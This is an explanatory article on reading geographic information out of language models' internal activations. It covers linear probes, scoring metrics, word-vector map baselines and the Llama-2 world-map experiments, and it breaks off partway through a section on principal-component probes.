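# Geographic interpretation of internal representations in language models

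## What it means to put a language model's internal states on a map

Geographic interpretation of language models is part of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their output. A researcher feeds place names to a language model, records the numbers the model computes while processing each name, and compares them with the places' positions on the Earth. The model was trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and was never given a map. If the numbers for Turin resemble those for Milan more than those for Manila, or if a simple formula turns the numbers into latitude and longitude, then the model has picked up some geographic information from the text, though researchers disagree about what kind.

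Mapping a model's internal states is different from asking it where Turin is. A model could answer every such question from memorised sentences, without any maplike internal representation, and it could also carry geographic information that never affects its answers. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) divides earlier work into tests of what a model can answer and tests of its internal representations. Some researchers use the word "probing" for both.

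### From a place name to a list of numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The tokenizer might cut the name of the English town Loughborough into "L", "ough" and "borough". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the names of places and historical figures through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of openly available models. This tokenizer split 97% of them into more than one token, with a median of three.

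Each token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. For example, the "borough" in Loughborough has the same embedding as any other "borough". Embeddings do not contain coordinates, and *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the token representations of place names do not explicitly encode which places are near each other.

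The list of numbers, or vector, then passes through the model's layers. Current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that token, called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer. In models that write text from left to right, such as Meta's Llama-2, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the model can combine information from the whole name at "borough" but not at "L".

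Each number in such a vector is called an activation. In the smallest Llama-2 model, which has seven billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 activations. The model produces 33 vectors for each token, one from the embedding and one from each of its 32 layers, so the three tokens of "Loughborough" yield about 400,000 activations. A researcher who wants to put the town on a map has to decide which of them to use.

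A neuron is a single unit of the network. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is its activation. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use "neuron" for each of the 4,096 values that come out of the attention step. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, use it only for units with their own input and output weights, which read from the residual stream and write to it. With either definition, a researcher can plot one neuron's activation by itself.

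A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "southern Italy". A direction is a list of weights, one per activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature may coincide with one neuron but usually spreads over many, and one neuron may contribute to several unrelated features.

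### Which token, which layer, which places

Researchers usually read the last token of the name, because in a left-to-right model it is the first token at which the whole name is available. Gurnee and Tegmark read the residual stream there, with the name alone or after a short prompt. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) puts each name X into the question "Where is X in the world?" and also reads the last token of X. In a left-to-right model, the words after X cannot affect that reading.

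Other researchers average the internal states over several tokens. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put place names in simple sentences such as "He lives in X" and took the mean over the name's tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues took the mean over the entire prompt. Averaging avoids relying on one fragment like "borough", but averaging over the entire prompt also mixes in every other word.

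The choice of layer matters as much. At layer 0, before any attention, the last token's vector is only the embedding of the name's final fragment, so any geography found there comes from that fragment alone. Later layers can combine the fragments of the name and add what the model learned to associate with it in training. De Sabbata and colleagues compared an early, a middle and a late layer of Mistral-7B (layers 7, 15 and 31, counting from zero), while Liétard and colleagues averaged the last four layers of each model.

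Trying every layer and reporting the one that scores best on the test places biases the result upwards, because part of that layer's lead is luck. Barenholtz avoided this by setting aside a fifth of the training places, choosing the layer on those, and scoring the test places once. This method would leak information in tests on unseen continents, because the training places came from every continent, so for those tests Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance at about 60% of the model's depth.

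Then there is the list of places. A gazetteer supplies names with coordinates, and whoever selects from it decides which world the model has to reproduce:

- Liétard and colleagues used 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 people, from a database by the company MaxMind, and 249 countries and territories, each reduced to its central point.
- Gurnee and Tegmark took 39,585 towns, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped any whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years.
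- De Sabbata and colleagues took about 20,000 populated places from GeoNames, a free gazetteer, in three areas: the United Kingdom, Italy, and four US states around New York.

Filtering places by page views removes those that probably never appeared in the model's training data, but it also biases the list towards the English-speaking world. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their data included many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so the word "station" could hint that a place was British.

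Ambiguous names are a harder problem. There is a Liverpool in New York State and a Verona in New Jersey, and Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo, which is also the name of a saint. "Westminster" often means the British government. Godey and colleagues give the example of Fully, a Swiss town whose name is indistinguishable from the English adverb in a word count. A prediction for such a name may be bad only because the model represents a different place from the one listed in the gazetteer.

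One remedy for shared place names is to delete duplicates. The United States has 31 Washington counties, and for such names Gurnee and Tegmark kept a place only if it had at least twice the population of the next largest namesake. The other remedy is to add a region, as De Sabbata and colleagues did with prompts that follow each place name with a province, a state or a country of the United Kingdom. The region identifies which Verona is meant, but it also gives the model the place's rough location. Gurnee and Tegmark had the same problem with entries like "Dallas County, Iowa", where the last token, the one they read, would have been the name of a state. They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" to move the state off that token, although attention can still carry information about the state to it.

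### Three ways to draw the map

Most of the field trains a probe, a simple model that predicts coordinates from activations. The standard kind is linear: *More than Correlation* (2023) describes it as a table of weights with one row for each activation and two columns, one for latitude and one for longitude. Let A be the table of activations, with a row for each place, and Y the table of true coordinates. The probe's predictions are AW, and training looks for the weights W that make

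‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily; this version of linear regression goes by the name of ridge regression. The penalty is there because a probe has thousands of weights. With 4,096 activations and only 200 countries to learn from, an unpenalised regression could fit any coordinates whatever, including random ones.

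Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful network trained on the activations might work out the geography by itself. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so if it succeeds, the information was already there in a form that such sums can extract. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one because a large gap in performance between the two would suggest that the model stores the information in a more complicated form.

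The second procedure needs no training on coordinates. The researcher picks one neuron or feature, marks every place on a map and colours each mark by the unit's activation for that place. If southern Italy comes out dark and northern Italy pale, the unit's activation varies with location. Among thousands of units, a few will look geographic by chance, so researchers also compute a measure of spatial autocorrelation such as Moran's I, which shows how similar the values of neighbouring places are. They can also map the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

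The remaining procedure compares distances by checking whether places farther apart on the ground have less similar vectors. The researcher computes the similarity for each pair of places, commonly as cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Liétard and colleagues used a coarser version, which checks only whether two cities in the same country have more similar vectors than two cities in different countries. The similarities are computed without using the places' locations, so the procedure cannot add geography that the vectors lack. But because every activation counts equally, it can easily miss geography that is there, since two cities may have similar vectors because both are capitals or ports. A probe can pick out the activations that help predict location, but it can also add geography that the vectors lack, because it learns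 the shape of the world from the coordinates in its training set.

### Scoring a probe

Suppose that a toy model produces only two activations for each name, and that training on other European cities has given a probe these weights:

latitude = 45 + 6 × (activation 1) − 2 × (activation 2)

longitude = 5 + 1 × (activation 1) + 8 × (activation 2)

Southern latitudes and western longitudes are negative. The test uses four cities that were not in the probe's training data. The activations are invented, and the true positions are rounded to whole degrees.

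| City | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | True position | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2.5 | 0.5 | 60° N, 11° E | 59° N, 11.5° E | 115 km |
| Madrid | −1.0 | −0.5 | 40° N, 4° W | 40° N, 0° | 340 km |
| Rome | 0.5 | 1.0 | 42° N, 12° E | 46° N, 13.5° E | 460 km |
| Warsaw | 1.5 | 2.0 | 52° N, 21° E | 50° N, 22.5° E | 245 km |

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. The latitude errors are −1, 0, 4 and −2 degrees, and their squares add up to 21. The true latitudes average 48.5, and guessing that average for every city would give squared errors that add up to 259. R² for latitude is therefore 1 − 21/259, or 0.92, and the same calculation for longitude gives 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Scores can also be negative, with no lower limit, and a probe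 that put all four cities at 60° N would score −2.0 for latitude.

These are high scores, yet the probe places Rome near Udine, in Italy's far north-east, and Madrid on the Mediterranean coast. R² can be high when only the broad layout is right, and the wider the area, the larger the local errors can be without lowering it much. Researchers therefore also report the error in kilometres along the Earth's surface. Some report the mean, which a few very large errors can inflate, and others report the median, which is about 290 km here. Gurnee and Tegmark observe that the same distance can matter more in some places than in others, since a 500 km error is more serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They add proximity error, which is the fraction of all predicted points that are closer to a place's true position than that place's own prediction is. The score expected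 by chance is 0.5, and lower is better.

These scores count only on places held out of the probe's training data, usually a random 20%. As a further check, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the places and retrained the probe, repeating this ten times, to measure its error when the representations carry no information about the coordinates.

Even a random split makes the test fairly easy. If the test set contains one Tuscan town, the training set probably contains a dozen others, and the probe can place the town roughly just by detecting that it is in Tuscany. Near-duplicates make the test easier still, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept all buildings in one complex, such as a university, on the same side of the split in their New York City dataset. A stricter test holds out a whole country or continent, so that the probe has to locate places there by extending a pattern learned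 from other regions.

Longitude poses a further problem because it runs from −180 to 180, and the two ends are the same line on the globe. Schaub (2022), in *RFC Errata*, a list of corrections to internet standards, quotes an example from the GeoJSON format for geographic data, in which a group of points in Fiji has a bounding box running from 177° E to 178° W. The box is 5 degrees wide, about 530 km. Written as 177 and −178, its edges are 355 apart, and their average falls near the Greenwich meridian. A probe that places a Fijian village a few islands too far west can therefore incur a larger penalty than one that places it in Africa. Measuring error as distance over the globe corrects the score but doesn't change how the probe is trained. Training the probe to predict a point on a sphere fixes both, because the point's three coordinates don't jump at the 180° line. Few named places lie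 near that line, so in most experiments researchers accept the flaw and have the probe predict latitude and longitude as ordinary numbers.

### What a good map may mean

Several things other than location can raise these scores:

- Frequency: text mentions some places far more often than others, and the model may have learned more about those.
- Spelling: an ending like "-borough" points to England even for someone who has never heard of the town.
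- Region names in the prompt: "Verona, New Jersey" contains much of the answer.
- Shared vocabulary: places in one region appear in text among the same words.

A map that passes checks for frequency, spelling and prompt wording can still be interpreted in three ways. The strongest interpretation is that the model represents where places are. Its activations would put Turin north-west of Rome and Palermo south of it, at roughly proportionate distances. The model could use its own coordinate system, which the probe would convert to latitude and longitude, much as one converts Fahrenheit to Celsius.

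A more modest reading is that the model represents only which country a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark explain how that alone could yield a good map. If the model has a separate direction for each country, all at right angles, and each place activates only its own country's direction, then a latitude probe can add up the country directions, each multiplied by that country's latitude. For any Italian town, the terms for other countries are zero and the sum is the latitude of Italy's centre. A map made this way puts Turin, Rome and Palermo on the same spot and places other countries correctly around them, but the arrangement of the countries comes from the probe's training data.

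The toy example shows how little R² penalizes this. Suppose a country-average predictor uses only each city's country and places the city at the average location of the training towns in that country. If those averages put Oslo at 62° N, 10° E, Madrid at 40° N, 4° W, Rome at 43° N, 12° E and Warsaw at 52° N, 19° E, the predictor scores an R² of 0.98 on both coordinates and beats the probe.

Barenholtz offers the most deflationary reading, in which neighbouring places share terms for language, culture and weather, a model trained to exploit relations between words gives them similar vectors, and a probe turns that similarity into a map. For example, De Sabbata and colleagues note that the Wikipedia articles on Loughborough and nearby Market Harborough both have "market town" in the first paragraph and "Leicester" in the second. The two towns could end up with similar activations for that reason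 alone, even if nothing in the model represents where they are.

These readings can overlap, since a model may come to distinguish countries through shared words, and finer differences in vocabulary might fix positions within them. But they predict different results. If the model encodes positions, a probe should order towns correctly within a country and place towns with some accuracy in a country left out of the probe's training data. If the model encodes only countries, the probe should fail to recover the order within each one. If shared vocabulary is enough, static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from which words occur together, should do about as well as the language model. None of the three procedures can establish that the model uses the information when it answers a question. A researcher can test that only by changing the activations while the model runs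 and seeing whether the answer changes.

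## Maps drawn from distances between word vectors

Years before large language models existed, researchers recovered maps from text using only counts of how often words occur together. Their results are a baseline for judging maps made from a language model's activations.

### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They took 50 of the largest cities in the United States and samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, all from 1994 to 1996. Many pairs of cities might never appear in the same paragraph in samples of this size, so they used latent semantic analysis instead of counting shared paragraphs. This method compares two words by all the other words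 that occur around them.

The method starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph. For the *New York Times*, the table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, on a logarithmic scale and with less weight for words that are spread evenly over the newspaper. Singular value decomposition then compresses each row to 300 numbers, the word's static vector, keeping the strongest patterns in the table. Memphis and Nashville can end up with similar vectors because both occur with "Tennessee", even if they never appear in the same paragraph. The cosines between the vectors of the 50 cities form a 50-by-50 table of similarities.

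### How a table of distances becomes a map

Multidimensional scaling is a way of drawing a map from nothing but the distances between its points. Suppose someone has the distances between four cities, rounded to 100 km, and no other information about where they are:

| | Boston | Los Angeles | Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 4,000 km | 1,500 km | 4,400 km |
| Boston | | 4,200 km | 2,000 km |
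| Los Angeles | | | 3,800 km |

1. Put Seattle anywhere on a blank sheet.
2. Put Boston 4,000 km away, to scale. Any direction will do, so take the point straight to the right.
3. Los Angeles is 1,500 km from Seattle and 4,200 km from Boston. Circles with these radii cross at two points, both about 80 km to the right of Seattle, with one 1,500 km above the Seattle–Boston line and the other 1,500 km below it. The distances give no reason to prefer either. Take the lower one.
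4. Miami is 4,400 km from Seattle and 2,000 km from Boston, which again leaves two points, one 2,000 km above the line and one 2,000 km below. The lower point is 3,880 km from Los Angeles and the upper one 5,200 km. The table gives 3,800 km, so Miami goes below the line.

The sheet now shows a recognisable outline of the United States. The 80 km left over comes from rounding and from flattening a curved surface. Placing Los Angeles above the line would have put Miami there too, producing a mirror image with Florida north of New England. Placing Boston in another direction would have rotated the whole map. All these versions fit the six distances equally well, so multidimensional scaling recovers the places' relative positions but not which direction is north. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged this limit, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) repeats it as a reason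 such maps contain no absolute locations.

With 50 cities there are 1,225 distances, and distances derived from newspaper text never fit a flat sheet exactly. A computer program therefore starts from a rough arrangement and moves the cities around to reduce the overall mismatch, called stress. One common definition is

stress = √( Σ (d<sub>ij</sub> − δ<sub>ij</sub>)² / Σ d<sub>ij</sub>² )

where δ<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between cities i and j according to the text, d<sub>ij</sub> is their distance on the map, and the sums run over all pairs. The program that Louwerse and Zwaan used compares squared distances but works on the same principle. Their three maps had stress values between 0.32 and 0.35 and accounted for 51% to 62% of the variance in the text-derived distances. Much of what made two cities' vectors similar therefore didn't fit on a two-dimensional map at all.

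A form of regression that shifts, turns and rescales one map to fit another gave the correlation between each of these maps and the real one. It was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The square of a correlation is the share of variance it accounts for, so the best map accounted for 28% of the variation in the cities' positions and the worst for 8%. Twenty-eight students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank square. Their average positions correlated at 0.81 with longitude and 0.83 with latitude, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for the newspapers, but the regression, which combines the two coordinates, gave the students a correlation of only 0.56.

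Some of the similarities had little to do with place. The cosine between New York and New Orleans was 0.88, and the vector for New York was also fairly close to those for "new book" and "new car". Newspaper stories tend to open with a city and its state, so shared state names could have linked Memphis to Nashville. To rule this out, Louwerse and Zwaan counted only how often two of the city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a collection of short word sequences from a trillion words of text. The combined correlation was 0.32, within the range of the newspaper results, though the corpus was about 250,000 times larger. Neither newspaper format nor shared state names can explain that result, but a correlation of this size is compatible with a map that only separates the coasts.

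### Middle-earth

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the approach to the fictional world of Middle-earth. The co-occurrences of city names in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude. These books have the advantage of being a small, closed body of text with no datelines or flight schedules. But Tolkien's characters mostly travel overland, so the plot puts the names of neighbouring places close together in the text.

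In the same work, some participants read Tolkien's texts and others memorised a map of Middle-earth. Both groups then placed the cities in very similar positions. The word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's, which suggests that people may learn some geography from the same patterns.

Latent semantic analysis compares whole contexts, so its success doesn't show whether place names have to occur together or only need to appear near the same words. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, tested this by controlling which words co-occurred, and concluded that direct co-occurrence is necessary. If that holds generally, a shared association with Tennessee is not enough for Memphis and Nashville, and the two names need to appear together somewhere in the text.

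### Predicting coordinates from word vectors

Unlike multidimensional scaling, a trained probe can give more weight to the parts of a vector that vary with location. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) compared a trained regression with raw cosines on the same vectors. The vectors came from Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns a fixed vector for each word by predicting the words near it, in this case from 100 billion words of news. Gupta and colleagues trained the regression to predict facts from the Freebase database about 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and tested it on places left out of training.

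They then calculated the distance between each pair of test places from the predicted coordinates and correlated it with the true distance. The correlation was 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. The raw cosines correlated much more weakly with true distance, at −0.45 for cities and −0.36 for countries. These correlations are negative because cosine measures similarity, which falls as distance grows. Some of the regression's advantage must come from ignoring similarities unrelated to location, and some may come from the coordinates used to train it.

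The cosine distances put German and Spanish cities much farther apart than they really are, and cities within each country slightly too close together, as one would expect if the vectors mainly group cities by country. The regression removed that distortion, but it moved Panama and Nicaragua towards South America and placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius. Text describes all these islands in similar terms, so a probe that relies on descriptions will put them together.

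Gupta and colleagues' regression predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical facts, but it also did well on international telephone codes. That success doesn't show that Word2Vec represents telephone codes. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and those beginning with 3 or 4 mostly European, so a vector that identifies the region is enough to predict the code roughly. For country numbers from an international standard, which run in roughly alphabetical order, the regression did worse than guessing the average. Latitude and longitude also vary by region, so the regression could have predicted them in the same way as the telephone codes.

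Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used coordinates to compare different kinds of word vector. They trained a ridge regression on 124 cities spread evenly over the world and tested it on 316 others. It predicted a point in three dimensions, which they projected onto the surface of a globe, so the 180° line caused no trouble. Random placement gives an average error of about 10,000 km. A selection of their results:

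| Vectors | Mean error | Median error | Ten nearest cities correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,040 km | 10,422 km | 3% |
| GloVe (6 billion words) | 2,604 km | 2,116 km | 22% |
| Word2Vec (five-word window) | 1,985 km | 1,642 km | 27% |
| FastText | 1,686 km | 1,429 km | 34% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 1,437 km | 1,159 km | 42% |

The last column shows how many of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the predicted globe were among its ten nearest in reality. Latent semantic analysis, the oldest method, did best. Konkol and colleagues found this surprising, and pointed out that it counts words over whole documents, while most of the other methods use only a few words on either side of each word. They also traced the largest errors to ambiguous names, such as Kobe, which is also the name of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck, which is also the name of the German chancellor.

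A median error of 1,159 km is roughly the distance from Paris to Rome. Konkol and colleagues compared their vectors only with random ones, so it is unclear whether guessing the average location in each place's country would have done as well. In Europe, that guess would almost certainly have done better, since no point in France, for example, is that far from the country's centre.

### Transformers against Word2Vec

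Liétard and colleagues asked whether transformers improve on these results. They tested a base and a large version each of BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions, along with the left-to-right model GPT-2 and Word2Vec. One probe was a Lasso regression, a linear model whose penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. The other was a small neural network with 100 hidden units. For their 3,527 cities they found the following (the last two columns are average cosine similarities):

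| Model | Mean error, linear probe | Mean error, network probe | Same country | Different countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 2,612 km | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| BERT base | 3,780 km | 4,195 km | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BERT large | 3,077 km | 3,315 km | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 km | 4,278 km | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 km | 3,876 km | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 4,613 km | 0.90 | 0.89 |

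Probes trained on shuffled coordinates had mean errors of about 7,000 km (linear) and 8,000 km (network), so all the models carry some geographic information. Liétard and colleagues expressed the improvement as

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled coordinates)

which comes to 0.56 for large BERT with the linear probe and 0.67 for Word2Vec with the network. For the 249 countries and territories the errors were larger, between about 3,600 and 5,700 km.

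They describe the predictions as accurate to the continent but not precise. Even that may overstate the accuracy of some of the models. Someone who knew only each city's country and guessed the centre of that country would rarely be off by 3,000 km, even in the United States. The probes therefore seem to have missed the country in many cases, and so to have done much worse than the country-only reading assumes.

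Word2Vec ranked first with the network probe and second with the linear one. Liétard and colleagues concluded that models which take context into account don't do significantly better than static vectors, and they suggested that model size and the amount of training text both matter. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of its training text, because Word2Vec learned from more than 100 billion words of news, where city names are common, and BERT from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Word2Vec also has one vector for a whole name, while the transformers' vectors were averages over the name's fragments. This averaging probably hurt GPT-2 most, because it reads only from left to right. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the base versions with both probes, which Liétard and colleagues took as a sign that more geography could be learned from text.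 The Llama-2 probes later tested this on far larger models.

Representational similarity analysis compares the similarity of places' vectors with the distance between those places on the ground. The two similarity columns of the table are a simple case. The full method correlates similarity with distance over all pairs of places, so a rotated or mirrored map scores the same as the original. Gupta and colleagues report correlations of this kind for raw cosines. Each city appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and ordinary significance tests would overstate the evidence. Researchers instead shuffle the place labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as strong.

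In every model, cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries, but the gap in average cosine ranged from 0.27 in Word2Vec to 0.01 in GPT-2 and large RoBERTa. These gaps are hard to compare because vectors from the upper layers of transformers tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the word, which pushes all the cosines towards 1 and limits how much they can differ. The average cosine between cities in different countries was 0.65 in large BERT and 0.24 in Word2Vec, so the largest possible gaps were 0.35 and 0.76. The actual gaps, 0.12 and 0.27, were both about a third of those maximums.

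Liétard and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge from two countries' vectors whether they share a border. It was right 81% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 50% when the answers were shuffled. The classifier could therefore recognise neighbours from the same vectors that gave country locations wrong by thousands of kilometres. They concluded that tests of local relations like borders are too easy, and that researchers should test the overall layout. The result also fits the word-association reading, since text often mentions neighbouring countries together.

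### An axis drawn from a few seed places

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of known locations. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used as few as four. They worked with embedding models, which return a single vector for any text a user sends, so the method needs no access to a model's layers. It starts from pairs of seed places at opposite ends of a scale, such as far north and far south. For each pair it subtracts the southern vector q from the northern vector p, and it adds up the differences:

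d = Σ (p − q)

The score of any other place, with vector c, is its cosine similarity with this axis:

score(c) = (c · d) / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

A high score means the place is more like the northern seeds than the southern ones. Ranking places by score orders them from north to south but does not give distances in degrees or kilometres.

Feuerstein and colleagues tried this on well-known places, many of them World Heritage sites, using Google's model text-embedding-004 and two seed pairs per axis. The scores correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude, and they ordered about 81% of all pairs of places correctly from north to south and 90% from east to west. With so few seeds, the method can learn almost nothing about the shape of the world from its training data, so these results are harder to dismiss than those of a large probe. However, longitude is easier than latitude to predict from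 continents alone, because the Americas, Europe with Africa, and Asia follow one another from west to east. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, and Feuerstein and colleagues suspect that its many replicas or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" caused the error.

They also looked for signs that the model represents longitude as a loop. They divided well-known populated places into three stretches, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, and correlated scores with the order of the places in each. The correlations were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93, and they took the last as a hint of a circular representation. Country names in the input texts, such as "Manhattan, United States", could explain that correlation more simply. Many well-known places between Tokyo and Manhattan are American, so an axis that only separated texts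 containing "United States" from the rest would already put most of that stretch in order.

The method assumes that the two seeds in a pair differ only in the property of interest, but real places always differ in other ways too. Suppose that a vector had two numbers, one for northernness and one for wealth, and that Oslo's were (1, 1), Maputo's (−1, −1), Sydney's (−1, 1) and Ulaanbaatar's (1, −1). The seed pair Oslo and Maputo gives the axis (2, 2), which is half latitude and half wealth. Sydney and Ulaanbaatar both score 0 on this axis, though they are more than 80 degrees of latitude apart. The axis could still correlate fairly well with latitude, because many rich countries are in the north. Adding a second pair, with Ulaanbaatar as the northern seed and Sydney as the southern one, changes the axis to (4, 0) because the wealth differences cancel out.

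Feuerstein and colleagues used randomly chosen seeds as a control when they applied the method to dates of news articles, but they report no such control for places. Seed pairs from within one country, such as Turin and Palermo, would keep differences between countries out of the axis, but those two cities still differ in wealth as well as latitude.

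## The map of the world read out of Llama-2

In Liétard and colleagues' tests, the best probe on a transformer placed cities with an average error of about 3,000 km, and they suspected that larger models would do better. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their models were about a hundred times larger than those in earlier work, and they used about ten times as many places. They tried to extract a map of the world, and much later work repeats, extends or disputes their result.

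### Places at three scales

Gurnee and Tegmark built one dataset for the whole world, one for the United States and one for New York City:

| Dataset | Places | Examples | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica, Caspian Sea | Places with fewer than 5,000 Wikipedia page views in three years |
| United States | 29,997 | Fenway Park, Columbia University, Riverside County | Towns under 500 people, postal codes with few inhabitants, smaller namesakes, Alaska and Hawaii |
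| New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge, Trump International Hotel | Buoys in the city's waterways |

The US dataset combines the American structures and natural features from the world dataset with colleges from DBpedia and counties, cities and postal codes from a collection of census data. The New York dataset comes from the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The paper also introduces three datasets of dates (the deaths of historical figures, the release of songs, films and books, and newspaper headlines) and runs the same tests on them.

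About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset had a state or province in the name. These were rewritten in the style of "Iowa's Dallas County", so the model received the region along with the place name. Some of the accuracy on the world dataset may come from those regions.

### Fitting the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a separate ridge regression on each layer. With A as the table of activations and Y as the table of true coordinates, the best weights have an exact formula:

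Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

Each part has its own job:

- AᵀY measures how closely each activation goes along with latitude and with longitude. (The raised T means that rows and columns change places.)
- AᵀA measures how closely each pair of activations goes together. Multiplying by the inverse, marked −1, stops the probe from counting the same information twice when two activations overlap.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λI makes the weights smaller.

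With a single activation a and a single coordinate y, the formula becomes ŵ = Σay / (Σa² + λ). Suppose three places have activations of −1, 0 and 1 and lie 10 degrees south of the average latitude, on it and 10 degrees north of it. Then ŵ is 20 / (2 + λ). If λ is 0, the weight is 10 and the fit is perfect. Raising λ to 2 reduces the weight to 5 and moves the predictions halfway back towards the average.

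Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, using only the training places. For each candidate λ, they predicted the location of each training place with a probe fitted to all the others, then kept the λ that gave the smallest error.

### Accuracy by model, layer and kind of probe

The table gives R² on the test places, at a layer about 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons.

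| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The world scores are high, but individual predictions can still be far off. Barenholtz repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B on the same places and the same split, and got an R² of 0.87, compared with the 0.88 that Gurnee and Tegmark report. For the nine-tenths of the places on which he also had other data, the median error was about 760 km. Predictions with errors of this size put most places in the right part of a continent, but often in the wrong country.

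The New York City dataset had the lowest scores. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this, because few people write about individual bus depots and housing blocks. The largest model also improved most over the smaller ones on this dataset, and they suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. An R² of 0.359 still leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation in position unexplained.

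Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits with research on factual recall, which has found that the MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve information about a subject, usually at the last token of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark started at layer 1, but Barenholtz also probed layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, where the vector is only the embedding of the name's last token. R² was already about 0.5 there, and the model's processing raised it to 0.88.

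The nonlinear probe improved R² by at most 0.02, and on the New York data it did worse than the linear probe with all three models. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that Llama-2 represents location linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can read. This result does not distinguish a map of positions from a list of countries, because a probe that adds up a separate direction for each country is also linear.

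### Prompts, random tokens and capital letters

If the model retrieved a place's location only when a question called for it, the prompt should affect the probe's accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark put several kinds of text before each name. Accuracy changed little or not at all when the text asked for the latitude and longitude, or when it hinted that the place was in the United States or in New York. They had reason to expect this, because a left-to-right model computes the vector for a name before it reaches the words that follow, so training favours vectors useful for many possible continuations.

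Putting ten random tokens before a place's name lowered the scores more than expected. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, probably because it breaks familiar names into unfamiliar fragments, but the drop was smaller. Llama-2 evidently works out the location anew each time rather than looking it up in a fixed table, since a table would give the same result whatever text came before the name.

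### Probes with far fewer weights

A probe on the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, enough to memorise a lot. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore reduced the activations by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the places' coordinates. They kept only the k strongest directions, or components, and trained probes on these with between a hundredth and a thousandth as many weights.

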